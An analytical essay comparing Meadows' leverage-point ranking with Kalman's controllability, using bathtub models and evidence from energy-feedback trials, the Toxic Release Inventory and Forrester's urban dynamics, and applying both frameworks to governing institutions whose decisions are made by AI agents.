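# Meadows' leverage points and formal controllability as guides to steering social systems run by AI

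## What are leverage points and controllability, and why compare them?

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in the system's behaviour. The term comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling and simulating firms, cities and economies as stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began developing the method in 1956. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who learned the method through Forrester's model of the world, later ranked twelve kinds of place to intervene in a system.

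Engineers look for controllability in aircraft, chemical reactors and other systems they have to steer. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. In a linear system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the system's variables and its inputs. The mathematician and engineer Rudolf Kalman found an exact test of controllability for these systems, called the rank test, which anyone with the equations can compute.

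Leverage points and controllability both concern someone who wants to change how a system behaves but can act on only part of it. Meadows advises that person on where to look, in ordinary language and without a guarantee. Kalman's controllability test gives a yes or no answer with a proof, but the answer is about a model that someone has to write down first. It is not obvious which is more useful for steering a real institution, especially when AI systems make most of its decisions.

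### A bathtub made of stocks, flows and loops

In The Solutions Journal's version of the essay, Meadows starts with a bathtub of water. The water is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The flows are the rates at which water enters through the tap and leaves through the drain, and the level changes when these rates differ. Meadows also counts nonphysical quantities as stocks, such as trust in public officials, which corruption drains and the experience of competent government refills.

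Stocks respond slowly even to sudden changes in their flows. A tap that delivers ten litres a minute needs ten minutes to put 100 litres in the tub, however quickly someone turns it on. Meadows applies this to policy, where a new law changes a flow and its effects take time to build up in the stock.

The width of the drain and the stiffness of the tap are parameters, numbers that set how strongly one part of a system acts on another. Tax rates and minimum wages are also parameters.

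A person at the tap might have a goal of exactly 100 litres. They compare the amount of water in the tub with the goal and open the tap in proportion to the gap, so the flow slows as the tub fills. This is a balancing loop, feedback that pushes a quantity back towards a goal. Meadows' usual example is a thermostat. Every balancing loop needs a goal, a way to detect departures from it, and a mechanism that responds. The loop's gain is how strongly it responds to a given gap.

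A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. The tub has no such loop, so Meadows uses the example of a bank account, where interest earns more interest. At five per cent a year, 1,000 dollars earns 50 dollars in the first year and 52.50 in the second.

Delay is the least intuitive item in this vocabulary. Suppose the tub is empty with the plug in, the goal is 100 litres, and the person adds water at a rate of a quarter of the gap per minute. If the person can see the true level, the water climbs towards 100 litres and never passes it. Now suppose the person relies on a slow gauge, whose needle moves towards the true level at a quarter of the difference per minute. The tap is then still running when the tub already holds 100 litres. The water peaks at about 130 litres after nearly ten minutes, the person bails out the surplus, and the level dips to about 95 before settling. With a gauge four times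 as fast, the water doesn't overshoot at all. Only the gauge differs between the three cases. Meadows finds the same mechanism in electricity supply, where a power station takes several years to build and then lasts for thirty, and the industry swings between too much capacity and too little.

### The same bathtub as a state with inputs and outputs

Control engineers use different terms to describe this tub. Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* called the object to be controlled the plant. Inputs are the quantities someone can change from outside, such as a car's accelerator or steering wheel, and outputs are the quantities someone can measure, such as the speed on the dial. The state is the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict what the plant will do afterwards.

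For a tub whose level the person can see, one number is enough. Write $x$ for the litres of water in the tub, $u$ for the rate at which the person adds water (negative when bailing), $k$ for the fraction that leaves through the drain each minute, and $y$ for the measurement:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx + u, \qquad y = x$$

The stock is the state $x$, the flows are $u$ and $kx$, and $k$ is a parameter. The term $-kx$ is a balancing loop, because a fuller tub drains faster. If the sign of this term is reversed, the equation describes the bank account.

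The sluggish gauge adds a second number to the state. The water level alone is no longer enough for a prediction, because what the person does next depends on the gauge's reading. If $m$ is the reading and $\tau$ the gauge's lag in minutes, then $dm/dt = (x-m)/\tau$, and the measurement is now $y = m$. Thissen (1976), a control engineer at Eindhoven who had helped analyse the world models of Forrester and Meadows, gave the general rule in *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models*. The state of a system dynamics model consists of all its stocks, including those that modellers include within delays.

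Both descriptions so far represent the same tub, but they treat the person at the tap differently. In Meadows' description, that person is part of the system, and the rule for opening the tap is another loop. In Kalman's, the input $u$ is left open, and controllability concerns what any possible sequence of inputs could achieve, before anyone has chosen a rule. Once a rule is fixed, say $u = (100 - m)/4$, $u$ is no longer a free input. Anyone who still wants to steer the tub has to change whatever remains adjustable, perhaps the goal of 100 litres or the 4 in the rule. This difference matters a good deal when software operates the tap and the people who want to steer the system don't control the tap directly.

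A single tub is controllable if the person can both add and remove water at any rate. Kalman's example of a system that is not controllable, translated into plumbing, is a pair of identical tubs with identical drains, fed in fixed shares from one pipe. If the pipe splits the water equally, the person can set the total to any figure but cannot control the difference between the tubs, because every litre added to one comes with a litre added to the other. If the left tub starts with 20 litres more and each drain removes water at a tenth of the contents per minute, the difference will be about 7 litres after ten minutes, whatever anyone does at the tap. Adding a second tap would make the pair controllable, and so, less obviously, would fitting drains of different widths.

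Kalman's 1960 definition required only that inputs can bring every state to zero. Gilbert (1963) quotes a broader wording of Kalman's, "any initial state can be transferred to any desired state", which is how the term is generally used. The two definitions are equivalent for continuous-time linear systems with constant coefficients.

A modeller who thinks in loops can explain why the water overshoots, but loops multiply quickly, as Thissen pointed out. Ten stocks that all act on each other and on themselves have 100 links and more than 1.1 million distinct loops, so the modeller has to choose a few loops to discuss. A list of states and links stays short and complete, but Thissen conceded that using one brings a "real danger of drifting away" into mathematics that no longer resembles the forces at work in the real system.

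### Where the two languages came from

Leverage points and controllability both come from the engineering of feedback. Raginsky's *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems* traces the mathematics to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the spinning devices that kept steam engines at a steady speed. By the 1930s and 1940s, engineers such as Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode were analysing feedback devices from the outside, by how the output signal related to the input signal.

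Forrester learned his trade at MIT during the Second World War, working on servomechanisms, motors that use feedback to hold a heavy object in position. Lane and Sterman (2011), in *Jay Wright Forrester*, describe the one he built to keep a ship's radar antenna steady while the ship rolled. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school. Managers at General Electric told him they were puzzled that their household appliance plants would run three or four shifts and then, a few years later, lay off half the staff. They blamed the business cycle. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls ruling columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, and working out by hand what the firm's hiring and stock rules would produce each week. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant.

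Lane and Sterman directly compare the firm with the antenna. Managers along the supply chain adjusted their orders to correct for changes in demand and inventory, much as the servomechanism adjusted the antenna to correct for the motion of the sea. The servomechanism damped the disturbance, but the supply chain amplified it, even though each manager acted sensibly on the information they had. As in the example of the sluggish gauge, the managers were responding to delayed information, but here several people were making separate adjustments.

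Forrester moved on from firms to cities in *Urban Dynamics*, and then to world population, industry and resources in *World Dynamics* (1971). *The Limits to Growth*, the study that made Meadows well known, followed nine months later.

Kalman's work addressed different problems. Raginsky lists what the older methods handled badly: systems whose behaviour changes with time, systems with several inputs and outputs, and instabilities inside a device that do not show in its output. Describing a system by its internal state dealt with all of these. *The people behind feedback and machines* (Nasir, 2026) dates this "state-space revolution" to 1956–1965. Kalman presented controllability in Moscow in 1960, at the first world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control.

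The two groups had the same intellectual ancestors but ended up with separate vocabularies because Forrester left for the management school just as the new theory was forming. Thissen observed that system dynamics had taken its emphasis on feedback loops from the older, classical branch of control engineering, and he urged its practitioners to borrow from the newer branch too. The groups also had a substantive reason to stay apart, because Forrester insisted that social systems are nonlinear. A warehouse, for example, ships whatever customers order until the shelves are empty, and then ships nothing. Such models can rarely be solved on paper, so he simulated them. Kalman's complete results were for linear systems, and in 1960 he described what was known about nonlinear ones as fragmentary.

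### Steering a system that AI runs

An AI-run social system is an institution, market or platform where AI systems make most of the operating decisions. One example would be a benefits office where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) check documents and decide claims, and human staff hear only appeals. Other examples would be an online marketplace where sellers' software sets nearly all prices, or a social platform where a model chooses what each user sees.

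Governments are moving in this direction. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document checks. The United Arab Emirates plans to convert half of its federal operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), a French summary of another outlet's report. The Emirati conversion is still a plan, and an office where agents check documents but officials decide the claims falls outside the definition.

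The companies that build AI systems now disagree publicly about how far such handovers should go. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly rejected that prospect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

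The benefits office shows why the choice of framework matters. Undecided claims are a stock, with applications flowing in and decisions flowing out. AI agents now control the flow of decisions, and their rule for deciding claims completes the feedback loop. Ministers can still set the budget, the eligibility rules, the agents' targets and the number of human reviewers. Experienced caseworkers are also a stock, and if they leave as the agents take over, ministers lose one of the inputs they used to steer the system. This would be a small instance of what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

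Suppose wrongful refusals start to rise. The minister needs to know whether to change the evidence the agents demand, the appeals procedure, or the target for clearing the backlog. The right direction is also uncertain, since stricter document checks might prevent errors or might lead to more refusals of honest people with untidy papers. According to Meadows, Forrester found that people inside a system often know where its leverage points are but push them in the wrong direction.

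Someone who knows where to intervene must also decide how strongly to do so. *Decoding the Black Box*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, lists transparent data practices, the involvement of diverse stakeholders and routine audits as leverage points. A minister who accepts that list still has to decide how many claims to audit and what to change when the audits find errors.

Finally, the minister may wonder whether any of the available inputs still affects the refusals, or whether the office has become like the two tubs on one pipe, where people can set the total but not the difference. Controllability directly addresses that question, and Meadows' ranking has no equivalent test. But knowing that the office is mathematically controllable would help little if the required inputs cost a thousand times the ministry's budget.

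## What does Meadows' ranking say, and why does she put the items in that order?

Meadows first wrote the ranking on a flip chart in the early 1990s, at a meeting about the new world trade system. In *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), written for the magazine Whole Earth and reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly, she describes being annoyed that people were inventing a huge system with little idea of how it would behave. The controls they had in mind were small changes to parameters and weak balancing loops. She got up and listed nine places to intervene, with numbers such as taxes and standards at the bottom and the mindset behind the whole system at the top.

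Meadows expanded the list from nine items to twelve in her 1999 essay. She made buffers and delays separate items, having treated them in 1997 as exceptions within other items. She also ranked the power to transcend paradigms first, after adding it to the 1997 list as item zero.

The order was never quite fixed. Azimuth's *Learning from Nature with System Dynamics* (2026), by the mathematician John Baez, lists the original nine as Meadows recalled them in 1999, with physical flows above both kinds of feedback loop. The 1997 essay puts physical flows below both, where they stayed when the list grew to twelve. The latest wording is in Meadows' *Leverage Points* (2008), a chapter of her posthumous book *Thinking in Systems*.

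### The twelve items, from weakest to strongest

Meadows ranks parameters, which are numbers such as tax rates, twelfth and last because changing them rarely changes a system's behaviour, by which she means its pattern over time. A stagnant economy usually stays stagnant, and a cyclical one keeps cycling. Her main example is the US national debt. Congress and the president argue over taxes and spending, but the debt keeps growing whichever party wins, only at a different speed. She also counts replacing the people in charge as a parameter change if the newcomers work with the same information, goals and rules. She accepts that parameters matter a great deal to the individual "standing directly in the flow", such as a worker on the minimum wage.

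Buffers are eleventh in Meadows' ranking. A buffer is a stock that is large relative to its flows, and it steadies whatever depends on it. Catastrophic floods are less common on lakes than on rivers, and a household with savings copes better with a bad month than one without. Meadows says there is sometimes "magical" leverage in changing a buffer's size, but she ranks buffers low because most are physical and, like the capacity of a dam, hard to change. An oversized buffer also makes a system slow to react.

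The physical layout of stocks and flows ranks tenth. Hungary's planners laid out its roads so that traffic crossing the country had to pass through central Budapest, and speed limits and traffic lights could not easily fix the resulting pollution and delay. Meadows calls the effect of physical structure "enormous", but says the structure is rarely a leverage point because rebuilding it is slow and expensive. It offers leverage when someone first designs the system.

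Meadows ranks delays ninth. She once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap, and the water swung between scalding and freezing as she tried to adjust it. The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how fast the stock is changing. She would rank delays high "except for the fact that delays are not often easily changeable", as with the time a child takes to grow up.

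The list moves from the physical parts of a system to information and control at balancing loops, in eighth place. Meadows expects more leverage there. She judges a balancing loop's strength relative to the disturbance it has to correct. For example, traditional limits on fishing were enough until sonar and drift nets let a few boats catch the last fish. The loop has to get stronger as the disturbance grows. Her suggestions for strengthening such loops include protecting whistleblowers and taxing pollution.

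Reinforcing loops are seventh. Wealth brings more wealth, for example, because rich people collect interest and poor people pay it. Meadows describes antipoverty programmes as weak balancing loops working against this strong reinforcing one. Inheritance tax and good public schools weaken the reinforcing loop itself, which she considers much more effective. She prefers slowing growth to strengthening the balancing loops because slower growth gives those loops time to work.

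Information flows, meaning who knows what, rank sixth. Meadows describes a Dutch housing development where some houses had the electricity meter in the basement and others in the front hall. Households that could see the meter used 30 per cent less electricity. The visible meter created a new feedback loop, without any change to prices or to the strength of existing loops. She ranks information above the loops because missing information is a common cause of trouble and is usually cheap to supply. But it has to reach the right people in a compelling form. Telling every user of an aquifer that the water level is falling might start a race to pump out the rest.

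Meadows ranks the rules of the system fifth, meaning its incentives, punishments and constraints. To show how much depends on the rules, she asked her students to imagine how people would behave in a college where students graded the teachers, or where a class received one grade as a group. She also takes the effort that lobbyists put into legislation as evidence that rules are powerful. She objected to the trade system mainly because of its rules, which she thought corporations had written for themselves.

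Self-organisation, a system's power to change its own structure, ranks fourth. For example, an immune system can develop responses to infections it has never encountered. Self-organisation ranks above the items described so far because it can change any of them, such as by adding a loop or a rule. It needs a varied stock of raw material, such as genes or ideas, and a way of testing new combinations.

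The goals of the whole system, which the people inside it may not recognise, rank third. Meadows thinks a corporation's real goal is to grow and bring more of the world under its control, and that profit, the goal most corporations would name, is only a condition of staying in business. Her example of someone changing a system's goal is Ronald Reagan, who repeatedly said the aim was to get government off people's backs and, in her view, shifted American public life by doing so. Goals outrank self-organisation because a system whose goal is central control will suppress the variety that self-organisation needs.

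Meadows ranks paradigms second. These are the shared and mostly unstated beliefs from which goals and rules arise. She borrows an example from Forrester, that no matter how a country writes its tax law, people will cheat, lobby for exemptions and weaken the rules until actual payments match what society considers fair.

Meadows ranks the power to transcend paradigms first. A person who realises that no worldview is simply true can choose whichever one suits their purpose. She describes the effects in sweeping terms (such people "bring down empires") but gives no specific example. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* studies English-style local government planning using her full list except for this item, which it omits as an unlikely place for a council to intervene.

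### What the order measures

To rank leverage points strictly, Meadows would need to measure the size of each change and the size of its effect. She has neither measure, and argues case by case. She ranks parameters by how much effect changing them has, and buffers, physical structure and delays by how hard they are to change. She ranks paradigms by effect too, although she says that societies resist changes to their paradigms more than any other change.

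The table shows roughly how the order would change if Meadows had used a single criterion throughout, based on her remarks about each item.

| Item and its place in the list | Ranked by size of effect alone | Ranked by ease of change alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Parameters | Still last | At or near the top |
| 11. Buffers | Up a few places | Near the bottom |
| 10. Physical structure | Up, probably past both kinds of loop | At the bottom |
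| 9. Delays | Up, probably past both kinds of loop | At the bottom |
| 8. Balancing loops | Down | Middle |
| 7. Reinforcing loops | Down | Middle |
| 6. Information flows | Little change | Near the top |
| 5. Rules | Little change | Middle |
| 4. Self-organisation | Little change | Low, because it means giving up control |
| 3. Goals | Little change | Low, except for a leader at the top |
| 2. Paradigms | Little change | High for one person, last for a society |
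| 1. Transcending paradigms | Little change | As for paradigms |

If Meadows had ranked the items only by the size of a change's effect, most of the upper half would stay where it is, and the physical items would move up to join it. Ranking them only by how easy the change is to make would nearly reverse the list, with tax rates and public meters at the top.

The bathtub with the slow gauge shows how the two criteria can favour different changes. A gauge four times as fast stopped the water from overshooting. The old gauge would also work if the person added water at a sixteenth of the gap per minute instead of a quarter, but the tub would then take about 33 minutes to reach 95 litres, rather than about 8 with the fast gauge. The faster gauge has the larger benefit, but adding water more slowly is easier and can be done immediately. Meadows likewise ranks growth rates above delays because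 slowing a system down is usually easier than speeding up its responses.

Meadows anticipated the objection that paradigms belong at the bottom of her list because they are harder to change than anything else. She answers that nothing about changing a paradigm is physical, expensive or even slow, since one person can come to see the world differently in a millisecond. She then concedes that "whole societies are another matter". This seriously weakens her argument, because she judges the effort by how easily one person can change, while the effects she claims for paradigms are effects on whole societies. Copernicus changed his own mind long before astronomy changed, and Adam Smith's idea about markets mattered because so many others came to share it.

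A more generous reading is that Meadows ranks items by their effect for a given effort, which is what leverage means for an actual lever. Rebuilding a road network takes money and decades, so physical structure ranks low. Changing a paradigm requires no construction, so paradigms rank high. But it would still take years of work to follow Meadows' advice, which is to keep pointing out the old paradigm's failures and to put people who hold the new one in positions of power. To compare that work with rebuilding roads, she would need a common unit of effort, and she doesn't offer one.

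Resistance to a change is different from the difficulty of making it. A child grows up slowly and a pollutant drains slowly out of an aquifer, though nobody opposes either. A law that forces factories to publish their emissions costs little, but factory owners may fight it for years. Meadows writes that the higher a leverage point is on her list, the more the system will resist changing it. She takes this resistance as a sign of power, but ranks physical things lower because they are slow to change.

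The principle that each item can reshape the ones below it explains the upper half of the list better than any of these. Paradigms give rise to goals, goals shape everything below them, and self-organisation can rewrite rules, information flows and loops. The principle doesn't explain the order lower down, since a buffer doesn't determine a tax rate and a delay doesn't determine the size of a buffer. It also doesn't fully explain the order near the middle. *Leverage Points* argues directly that goals outrank self-organisation and that reinforcing loops outrank balancing ones, but never explains why rules outrank information.

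Meadows claimed less for the order than many people who use it do. She called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and wrote that every item has exceptions that can move it up or down. She also said she had no quick formula for finding leverage points and would need months or years to analyse a given system. So the minister in charge of the benefits office can't conclude from the ranking that a new appeals rule will do more good than a larger budget, but can use it as a reminder that rules and goals can also be changed when everyone is arguing about the budget.

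### When a parameter has leverage

The most important exception to the ranking involves parameters, the bottom item. Meadows writes that a parameter becomes a leverage point when it enters a range that sets off something higher on the list. Her usual examples are interest rates and birth rates, because they set the gain of reinforcing loops.

Suppose a bank account earns five per cent interest a year and its owner spends four per cent of the balance each year, so the balance grows by one per cent. If the interest rate falls to 4.5 per cent, the balance still grows, but more slowly, and Meadows would say that its behaviour hasn't changed. If the rate falls to three per cent, the balance shrinks. Changing the interest rate therefore changes the account's behaviour only if the rate crosses four per cent.

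Almost every parameter in a social system affects the strength of some loop, so this exception could apply to almost all of them. Meadows' defence is that critical ranges are rare, because most systems have evolved or were designed to stay away from them. In the Nonprofit Quarterly reprint, she says she could drive Forrester's world model into chaos by raising the growth rate of capital, but only at rates equivalent to doubling the economy within a year. This example covers one parameter in one model, and she doesn't count how often real institutions are near a critical range. Someone who wants to know whether a particular tax or target is near one can't rely on the ranking and has to study that system.

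Goals also blur the boundary, because Meadows describes system goals in *Leverage Points* as parameters that can make big differences. A central bank's two per cent inflation target would rank twelfth as a number and third as the goal of the bank's whole operation. Meadows partly deals with this by separating the small goals of individual loops, such as a thermostat setting, from the goal of an entire system, but the line between them depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the system. A claims-processing target might be a minor setting for a government and the overriding goal of the office that has to meet it.

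### Pushing in the wrong direction

Forrester's warning that people push leverage points the wrong way came from his work with companies. In the 1997 essay, Meadows quotes him as finding this mistake time after time. The 2008 version of the claim is slightly milder, with people making the mistake "more often than not".

Meadows' largest example of a leverage point pushed in the wrong direction is growth, which Forrester identified using his world model. Governments try to increase it when, in her view, they should slow it. Another example comes from Forrester's study of cities, in which he concluded that a city should have less subsidised low-income housing. She gives smaller examples throughout the list. Governments subsidise prices that would guide people better if they reflected full costs. Financial firms shorten the delays in moving money and information, which Meadows thought would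 produce "wild gyrations". Organisations remove emergency safeguards because they seldom use them. They see no harm for a while, but become less able to survive a shock.

Meadows describes both the organisation that drops its safeguards and the company that lobbies for a subsidy as pushing the wrong way. That makes sense from the point of view of the whole system, but it hides the difference between a mistake and a conflict of interest. The organisation may misjudge the consequences because the savings come at once and the damage comes later, and better modelling might help it. The company may understand the consequences and want the money anyway. Better modelling wouldn't change its mind, so a government would need a rule against the subsidy or a way to expose it.

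Which direction is wrong also depends on what someone wants from the system. Meadows judges growth by its effects on hunger, pollution and resources, while a finance minister facing an election might judge it by employment next year. Even people who agree on the aim can't tell from the ranking which way to push. Meadows lists information flows sixth, for instance, but a reader still has to work out whether a given system needs more information, less, or the same information sent to different people. If Forrester's experience is typical, a list of strong places to intervene could do harm when used by someone who pushes the wrong way, and the harm would be greatest at the top of the list.

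### Four groups in place of twelve items

*Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Abson, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) simplifies Meadows' ranking by sorting the twelve items into four groups of three. Parameters, buffers and physical structure became "parameters". Delays and the two kinds of feedback loop became "feedbacks". Information, rules and self-organisation became "design", and the top three items became "intent". Parameters and feedbacks are shallow leverage points in this scheme, and design and intent are deep ones.

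The regrouping replaces Meadows' mixture of reasons with a single reason, that each level of a system constrains the next. According to Dorninger, Abson and colleagues' *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, a 2020 review with the same main title, a system's intent shapes its design, the design determines what feedback the system provides, and the feedback determines which parameters people can or should adjust. Ives, Abson and colleagues (2018) apply this to conservation in *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability*. The share of land under protection is a parameter, the right of other species to persist is a matter of design, and whether people respect nature or exploit it is a matter of intent. They expect more from changing design and intent, but still call an increase in protected land crucial.

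Four groups are also easier to apply consistently than twelve items. Dorninger and colleagues used them to classify the interventions in 301 empirical papers on food and energy systems. Parameters accounted for 41 per cent of the classifications, feedbacks for 17, design for 37 and intent for 5. Meadows had guessed that 95 per cent of attention goes to parameters, and later jokingly raised the figure to 99. The review's figure is far lower, even though it counts buffers and physical structure as parameters, but she was talking about politics and everyday management, so a survey of academic papers can't refute her. The review supports her more clearly at the other end of the scale, since few researchers study goals or paradigms.

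The simplification mostly distorts the physical items. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations* quotes Abson and colleagues' description of parameters as "modifiable" and "mechanistic". That description fits a tax rate but not a road network or a dam, which Meadows ranked low because people can't easily modify them. Later summaries add to the confusion. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, describes shallow leverage points as relatively easy to act on and weak in their effects. For buffers, physical structure and delays, Meadows said nearly the opposite about both ease and effect. Someone who relied on the summary might dismiss a badly laid-out transport network as a shallow problem.

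Design, too, covers very different interventions, from a meter in the front hall to a new constitution. The largest share of the 37 per cent in the review consisted of producing new knowledge, which Dorninger and colleagues coded as information flows. They call this almost a natural bias, since researchers tend to recommend research. The same figure would mean something quite different if it consisted mainly of proposals to change who writes the rules. The obesity study kept Meadows' items separate for a similar reason. It objected to another condensed version, which groups physical structures, relationships and information flows under "system structure", although each is likely to need a different kind of intervention.

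Constraint can also run upwards, from stocks and loops to rules and goals. Meadows describes how wealth accumulates through a reinforcing loop until the wealthy can persuade government to weaken the taxes that were meant to restrain them. The stock of wealth and the loop that builds it have then changed the rules, and perhaps the government's goal as well. A reformer who assumed that influence only flows down from intent would look first for a change in values, and might overlook the effect of accumulated wealth.

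Baez divides the list differently, by whether a system dynamics modeller can put an item in a diagram. The standard diagrams show parameters, loops, physical flows and information flows, but not rules, power over the rules, the goals of the whole system or paradigms. Meadows' own discipline therefore has the most trouble representing the items she ranked highest, and her reasons for ranking them there come mostly from history and personal experience.

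Practitioners also have difficulty finding leverage points in a particular system without a full simulation. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation*, which looked for them in diagrams of a city's food system, notes that there is still no standard, widely accepted method. In Azimuth, Baez writes that he had hoped Meadows' hastily drawn list would grow into a rigorous, experimentally tested theory, but that this has not quite happened.

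## Does the evidence support the ranking?

Meadows argued for the ranking largely from stories, and researchers have since measured some of the effects she described. Her two best-known stories, about household electricity meters and a public register of factory pollution, concern information flows, which are sixth on her list. She also relied on Forrester's study of cities for her warning that people push leverage points the wrong way.

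### The electricity meters

In Meadows' story of the Dutch houses, those with visible meters used 30 per cent less electricity. She introduces it with the words "the story goes". Pearce (2016), in *The Simplest Way to Improve Performance*, credits Meadows with a fuller version, which places the houses near Amsterdam during the energy crisis of the early 1970s and puts the difference at one third. Neither version includes the number of houses or the names of the people who measured the difference.

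Even if the figure is right, the meter may not have caused the difference. In Pearce's version, people first noticed that some houses used less electricity and only then looked for a reason, and a search like that often turns up something. The Dutch were also paying unusually close attention to energy at the time, so a visible meter may have helped people who already wanted to cut down.

*The impact of real-time energy consumption feedback* (2025) reports a trial that offered a randomly chosen half of the participating households a monitor showing their energy use in real time. The monitor reduced electricity use by 2.2 per cent and natural gas use by 6.9 per cent. A household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year would save 66, compared with 900 if Meadows' figure held. A survey suggested that the monitor worked mainly by making people notice what energy cost them.

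OECD OPSI's *Energy savings achieved with energy consumption managers* describes Dutch experiments with almost identical savings, possibly from the same trial. The experimenters also tried a phone and tablet app, and emails combined with a website, but could establish savings only for the in-home display. This fits Meadows' point that information has to be where people will see it.

Apps have had mixed results elsewhere. In *Making smart meters smarter the smart way*, Gosnell, Martin and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 customers of a British energy retailer. Some could see only their monthly consumption, while others could also see a breakdown of their electricity use and compare themselves with similar households. The extra feedback cut consumption by nearly 4 per cent on average, even counting the many customers who never signed in.

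Garg, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Cost Digital Interventions*, found no average saving among 45,000 households in Hanoi, although their trial was large enough to detect a change of one per cent. All the households already had the electricity company's app and could look up their daily use. A third of them also got a graph of the current price tier on the app's home page, and another third got a gauge of their consumption and bill so far. Neither addition made people more likely to open the app. The price graph may have led to small savings late in the billing period, but only among people who already checked the app regularly. Because the control group could also see its consumption, the trial tested the effect of adding information, not of making a hidden meter visible.

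Reviews that pool many studies also find savings well below 30 per cent. *Money doesn't matter!* cites an earlier estimate that feedback saves 7 per cent on average, with wide variation. Buckley, in *Incentivising households to reduce electricity consumption*, combined 105 results from 39 papers and found that real-time feedback and information about money had the largest effects. The effects were generally smaller than in earlier reviews, which Buckley attributes to studies with larger samples and proper control groups.

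One recent result from Amsterdam matches Meadows' figure. I amsterdam's *New AMS Institute and MIT research offers a breakthrough in energy poverty* (2025) reports a 33 per cent drop in electricity use among households that struggled to pay for energy. But these households received coaching as well as smart technology. According to Amsterdam750 (2025), a site for the city's 750th anniversary, researchers visited 167 homes and installed radiator foil, draught strips and water-saving showerheads along with real-time displays. The total drop therefore does not isolate the effect of the displays.

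The trials support Meadows' claim that information can change what people do when prices stay the same. But the typical effect on electricity use is closer to a tenth of the effect in her story, and sometimes there is none.

### The Toxic Release Inventory

Meadows' other story is about the Toxic Release Inventory. A 1986 US law required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the government published the figures. Meadows stresses that the law neither banned the emissions nor fined anyone for them, yet emissions fell by 40 per cent by 1990.

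Sightline Institute's *Pollution Vanishing in the Sunshine?* (2011) says that reported toxic air emissions in the northwestern states had fallen by more than 70 per cent since 1991, with similar declines across the country. It attributes the fall to many causes, including cleaner technology. A factory's owners might install cleaner equipment because the published figures embarrassed them, because the equipment was cheaper to run, or because a regulator was about to require it. The reporting duty applied to whole industries at once, so it is hard to find comparable factories that show what would have happened without it.

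The dates also complicate Meadows' explanation. The first reports covered 1987, but the public did not see the national figures until 1989, which left little time for public pressure to cut emissions by 1990. Firms may have acted earlier because they knew publication was coming. In that case the law still worked, but more through the threat of embarrassment than through neighbours' reactions.

Some of the reported fall in releases may not have been real. Factories estimate many of their releases, so a new method of estimating can lower the reported total without any change in what they actually release. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show falls as large as those the firms reported.

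Even a real fall in tonnage may not mean a fall in harm. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, points out that an ounce of one chemical can be more toxic than ten pounds of another. It has a political interest in playing down the inventory, but it quotes a similar warning from the Environmental Protection Agency that the figures show releases, not people's exposure. A factory that replaced ten tonnes of a mild solvent with one tonne of a much more poisonous one would appear to have cut its pollution by 90 per cent.

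Disclosure may well have reduced pollution, but the 40 per cent figure also includes the effects of other causes and of changes in reporting.

### Does subsidised housing harm cities?

Forrester published *Urban Dynamics* in 1969. In it he argued that building subsidised low-cost housing makes a declining city poorer.

Forrester's argument assumes that a city has a fixed area and that people move in when it offers them more than the places around it. In his model, new low-cost housing draws in people who need jobs and uses up land where employers could have built. The city ends up with more jobseekers and fewer jobs. Its tax base shrinks while its welfare costs rise, until poor people find it no more attractive than anywhere else. Forrester proposed demolishing some of the slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses to use the land.

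Critics objected that the model had no suburbs and that Forrester relied more on the judgement of people who knew cities than on statistics. They also objected to what he counted as success, which I think is the main issue.

Suppose 10,000 unemployed people leave a city after it demolishes their homes. Unemployment in the city falls, but the country has as many unemployed people as before unless new businesses hire them.

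Forrester's defenders could answer that poor residents who stay also gain, because in the model more of them move into skilled work. Forrester later recalled a social scientist telling him that the results were unacceptable whether or not they were right. He also said that city officials and inner-city residents often came to accept the results after several hours with the model. His complaint is fair against people who dismissed the work without reading it, but the agreement of officials and residents doesn't test whether the model is right.

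Meadows offered a different defence, that American cities were by then tearing down the housing projects that had been in fashion when the book appeared. The demolitions show that many projects failed, but not necessarily for the reason Forrester gave. Poor maintenance or racial segregation could have ruined them without affecting the supply of land for business. Her 1999 wording, as quoted in Marcus Jenal's newsletter essay *Stop Using Leverage Points*, also made a narrower claim, that subsidised housing does harm when it comes without an equivalent effort to create jobs.

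The example also fits the ranking poorly. Housing is a physical stock and a subsidy is a parameter. Both are near the bottom of Meadows' list, yet changing them had a large effect in Forrester's model.

### Comparing interventions at different levels

Testing Meadows' ranking requires comparing the effects of interventions at different levels. The review of food and energy research by Dorninger and colleagues sorts interventions into levels based on her list, but its percentages measure how much research addresses each level, not how well the interventions work.

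Dorninger and colleagues recorded the outcome of each intervention but not how large it was, and they included outcomes that had only been proposed. Lower emissions and more efficient technology came mostly from changes to parameters. Where the outcome was a shift in norms or paradigms, more than half of the interventions targeted intent. The finding about norms and paradigms is nearly circular, because targeting intent means trying to change people's values.

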